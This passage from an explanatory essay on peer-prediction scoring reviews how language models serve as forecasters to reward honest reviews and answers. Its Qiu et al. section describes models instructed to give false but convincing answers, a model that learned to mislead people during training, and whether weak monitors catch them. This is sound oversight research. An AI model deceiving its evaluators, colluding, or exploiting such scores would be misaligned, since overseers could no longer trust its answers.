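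The proof assumes a shared prior, which the requester need not know. It also assumes that for any two answers Bob might have, Alice would make different forecasts in at least some cases. The three participants can have different tastes, and they need to answer only one question.

On average, the improvement equals the mutual information between Bob's and Carol's answers, conditional on what Alice already knows. This reduces the reward for signals that take little effort to obtain. The figures below come from applying the rule to Kong and Schoenebeck's essay model, with Alice relying only on her own view of the attribute in question.

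| What all three judge | Information Bob's answer gives about Carol's | The same, given Alice's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.0129 | 0.0095 |
| Writing | 0.2218 | 0.0629 |
| Length | 0.6931 | 0 |

Everyone sees the length correctly, so Alice can predict Carol's answer without Bob's help. Opinions of the writing vary a little, so Bob's opinion still helps her, and reporting it pays him more than six times as much as reporting his opinion of the quality. The rule therefore removes the reward for reporting a low-effort signal that the forecaster sees perfectly, but only reduces it when she sees the signal with some error.

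### Letting a language model make the forecasts

A language model can calculate a probability for any review a colleague might write, which no reviewer could do. Lu and colleagues give a model one review and use it to calculate the probability of a peer's actual review. The first reviewer's score is the logarithm of that probability. This is Miller and his co-authors' original peer prediction, with the language model supplying the prior.

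One review can help predict another because both share a writing style or repeat the paper's abstract. To remove differences in style, Lu and colleagues have a model summarise every review in standard wording. In a second version of the score, the model also gets the abstract, so restating it adds nothing to a reviewer's score. If skimmers learn only what the abstract contains, the second version removes their advantage over people who read nothing, but keeps the guaranteed advantage of careful reviewers over skimmers.

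The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If its forecasts lose at most ε in expected logarithmic score compared with perfect ones, a reviewer whose peer is careful and honest can gain at most ε by misreporting. But the requester has to multiply the scores to make up for effort, which multiplies this possible gain too. In the essay model, the multiplier was about 261 when one rate covered every level. An error of 0.01 would then let a student gain up to 2.6 points by misreporting, almost as much as the 3 units of extra effort that reading for quality takes. Lu and colleagues call their accuracy assumption strong.

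They tested the scores on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses and on reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. When they replaced one ICLR reviewer's text with a review by GPT-4, the average score fell, and it fell further with GPT-3.5. The version of the score that included the abstract penalised both replacements more heavily. The peer's review was still the original, so the test shows how a single shirker would fare among ordinary reviewers. It doesn't show what would happen if everyone submitted a model's review.

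### Judging stronger models with weaker ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use the three roles to evaluate language models whose answers nobody can reliably check. Several participant models answer a question, and a smaller model acts as forecaster. A participant's score is the average over the other participants of

ln P(their answer | her answer) − ln P(their answer),

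where both probabilities come from the small model. Before each forecast, it sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so it can learn how they usually write. Typical answers run to between 300 and 1,000 words and include the reasoning, which counts for more of the score than the final answer does.

The first of two theorems assumes that all the models share a prior. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays participants more. The second allows priors to differ, provided they are independent draws from the same population and don't differ too much. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and forecasters. How many are enough depends on how far one answer can change the probability of another and how far the models' beliefs can differ. Suppose each is at most a factor of 2.7, a question has four possible answers,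 and the requester wants 95% confidence that the gain from lying is at most 0.1. About 1,500 participants and as many forecasters are then enough. With free text of up to about 1,000 characters, the figure rises to 1.6 million. Smaller numbers may also be enough, but the experiments used far fewer, in many cases four participants and one forecaster, so the second theorem doesn't cover them.

The evidence for small groups therefore has to come from the experiments. These used 37,079 questions in 85 domains and models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters, a rough measure of size. Larger models generally earned higher scores. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where more accurate models tended to score lower.

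To test deception, Qiu and colleagues told some participating models to give false but convincing answers, then removed any hints that the answers were false. They compared peer prediction with the usual alternative, in which a judge model rates each answer from 1 to 10. Direct ratings were worse than chance at identifying honest answers when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the forecaster, and generally worked better as the size gap grew.

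Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the forecaster to a juror hearing an informant. A weak juror has to rely on the testimony, so a true account helps much more than a false one. The difference is small for a capable juror, who can work out most of the case alone. However, the advantage of honest answers did not shrink steadily as forecasters got larger. When a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave both an honest and a deceptive answer, the honest one scored higher on 79% of questions with a forecaster of 360 million parameters, 44% with a Qwen forecaster of 3 billion, and 74% with another copy of the 7-billion model.

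A separate comparison measured how well the scores predicted whether an answer was correct. The participants had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters.

| Size of forecaster or judge | Correlation for peer prediction | Correlation for direct ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
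| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest forecaster, correct answers scored lower on average than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain the negative correlations. A requester with a capable and trustworthy judge would do better to use its ratings directly.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the score is useful as a training reward. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score. The scores came from a forecaster with 135 million parameters that had not been trained for the task. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy and did better than when it was trained on direct ratings, even those from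 a judge with 7 billion parameters. But only one of the four participants who produced the answers was instructed to deceive, so honest participants were always in the majority.

A forecaster with 7 billion parameters scored deceptive participants above honest ones when at least two of the four people in a group were deceptive. A forecaster with 360 million parameters still scored honest participants higher when two were deceptive, but its results were mixed when three were. Even then, a deceptive participant would on the whole have scored higher by switching to honesty.

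In slides for a conference talk, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that under their scheme, as under Kong and Schoenebeck's, a participant gains nothing by reporting information she knows nobody else has. They suggest making the group large and diverse, so that nobody can be sure she alone has the information, but they describe this and their similar suggestion for dealing with collusion as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

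### Asking whether two texts share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, avoid calculating the probability of a whole text. They show a language model two responses and ask whether both concern the same source document. Half the total-variation figure for the information the responses share is then at least

share of matching pairs recognised + share of mismatched pairs recognised − 1.

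If the model recognises 80% of the matching pairs and 70% of the mismatched ones, the score is 0.5.

Robertson and Koyejo tested this in ten domains, including with attacks that altered the responses to mislead the evaluator. Under attack, their score distinguished faithful from problematic responses with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC for direct ratings by a language model fell to between 0.54 and 0.67.

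Reviewers can easily exploit the question about sources if they all do so. If two reviewers wrote only the paper's title, every pair would be recognisable and they would earn the maximum score of 1. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that the link between their score and quality can fail if participants add "shared but unhelpful overlap". They therefore treat the observed link as evidence only about the domains they tested.

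*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on seven data sets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. It tested whether each score agreed with human ratings, fell when content was removed, and stayed level when padding was added or the tone was changed. Direct ratings by a language model agreed best with human ratings but were easy to inflate. Scores based on mutual information were much harder to inflate. The most robust was a new one that compares texts statement by statement, and its agreement with human ratings was still competitive.

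One of their tests replaces a full peer review with one based only on the abstract. This comes close to testing a low-effort signal, but the text used for comparison doesn't change, so the test has the same limitation as Lu and colleagues' experiment.

A requester who has a trusted text can avoid the problem by comparing workers' answers with that text instead of with a peer's answer. Wu and Hartline's *ElicitationGPT* (2024) does this, so it is a kind of spot check for written answers.

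### Paying people to explain themselves

An honest forecast can leave out information that others need to use it. Suppose a requester starts at 50% on whether a result will replicate, and two reviewers each say 80%. The combined probability is 94% if they rely on separate evidence, but still 80% if they both rely on the same blog post. The requester needs the reviewers' reasons to distinguish these cases.

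*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) models each person's evidence as a collection of pieces, some of which others also hold. If half of the evidence overlaps, the best estimate from the two numbers in the example is 86%. With that much overlap, forecasts from any number of people are worth no more on average than forecasts from two people with separate evidence. When people also give reasons, later participants can discount evidence they have already heard, so the group reaches that level faster and can exceed it if newcomers keep bringing new evidence.

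In the payment scheme, people arrive one at a time, read all earlier reports, and give a probability and, if they wish, a reason. A supervisor updates a forecast after each report. Once the outcome is known, each person is paid in proportion to how much their report improved the supervisor's logarithmic score, and the supervisor earns more for accurate forecasts.

This alone gives nobody a reason to explain. The supervisor trusts the reports and has no private information, so he adopts the latest probability with or without a reason. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore have the supervisor commit in advance to ignoring any report that comes without one. An explanation is then worth writing if

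payment multiplier × expected improvement in score > cost of explaining.

If someone expects to move the forecast from 50% to 80% and she needs 2 points to make up for the effort of explaining, the multiplier must be above 10.4. If she expects to move it only from 80% to 85%, the multiplier must be above about 239. The theorem's multiplier is based on the average improvement expected in advance, so a person who turns out to have little to add may still prefer to say nothing.

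The scheme pays as much for a false reason as for the real one if both support the same probability. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying people for improvements in the supervisor's later forecasts, since only the real reason lets later participants combine the evidence correctly.

The main version needs an eventual outcome, so it suits predictions better than essay grades. For questions without one, Srinivasan and colleagues outline a variant that stops with a small probability after each report and uses the final forecast in place of the truth. A lone geographer might do better in this variant than under ordinary peer prediction, because she can give the distances from Maine and Florida to Africa, and the next person can check them without having known the answer. The formal model doesn't include such checking, though Srinivasan and colleagues expect later participants to correct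 misleading reasons. They ran no experiments on either version.

### Shared styles, sources and mistakes

Of the signals that take little effort to produce, style is the easiest to remove from written answers. Rewriting every answer in a standard style hides much of it. A forecaster who has seen a participant's earlier answers can also predict her usual style, so the participant earns nothing extra for repeating it.

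A shared source is harder to remove, because the requester has to know what it is. Lu and colleagues' method removes what reviewers could take from the abstract, but not from the introduction or a chatbot's summary of the whole paper. Qiu and colleagues' score removes such a source only if the forecaster already knows what it says.

Shared mistakes are the hardest case, because whether an honest answer improves the geographer's score depends on how well the forecaster understands those mistakes. Suppose the forecaster starts by giving Florida an 89% chance and Maine 6%, while the geographer expects 78% of people to write Florida and 20% to write Maine. If her answer moves the forecaster to her figures, she gains 0.12 on average by writing Maine. If the forecaster instead assumes that most people will agree with her and moves to 80% for Maine and 15% for Florida, she loses 0.87 on average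 and would do better to write Florida. In free text, she could limit the loss by adding that most people will say Florida, provided the forecaster uses this information.

A weak forecaster may be useful against isolated lies and still be a poor defence against low-effort signals. Because it can infer little by itself, it relies heavily on the source's answer. It also can't predict much of what participants share, so it rewards shared shortcuts and misconceptions as if they were expertise.

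Qiu and colleagues checked that their results didn't just reflect similarity among honest participants. They used models from three families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones, and weaker forecasters still tended to detect deception better. They found the same with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback. But the models told to deceive each had to invent their own falsehood, and nothing led them all to the same one.

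Models from different companies can still share tendencies. Using the preference data from their study of copied labels, Zhang and colleagues measured how much GPT-3.5's labels had in common with other models' labels after accounting for a second set of GPT-3.5 labels. The total-variation figure was 0.12 with Mistral's model and 0.13 with Phi, compared with about 0.05 for random answers.
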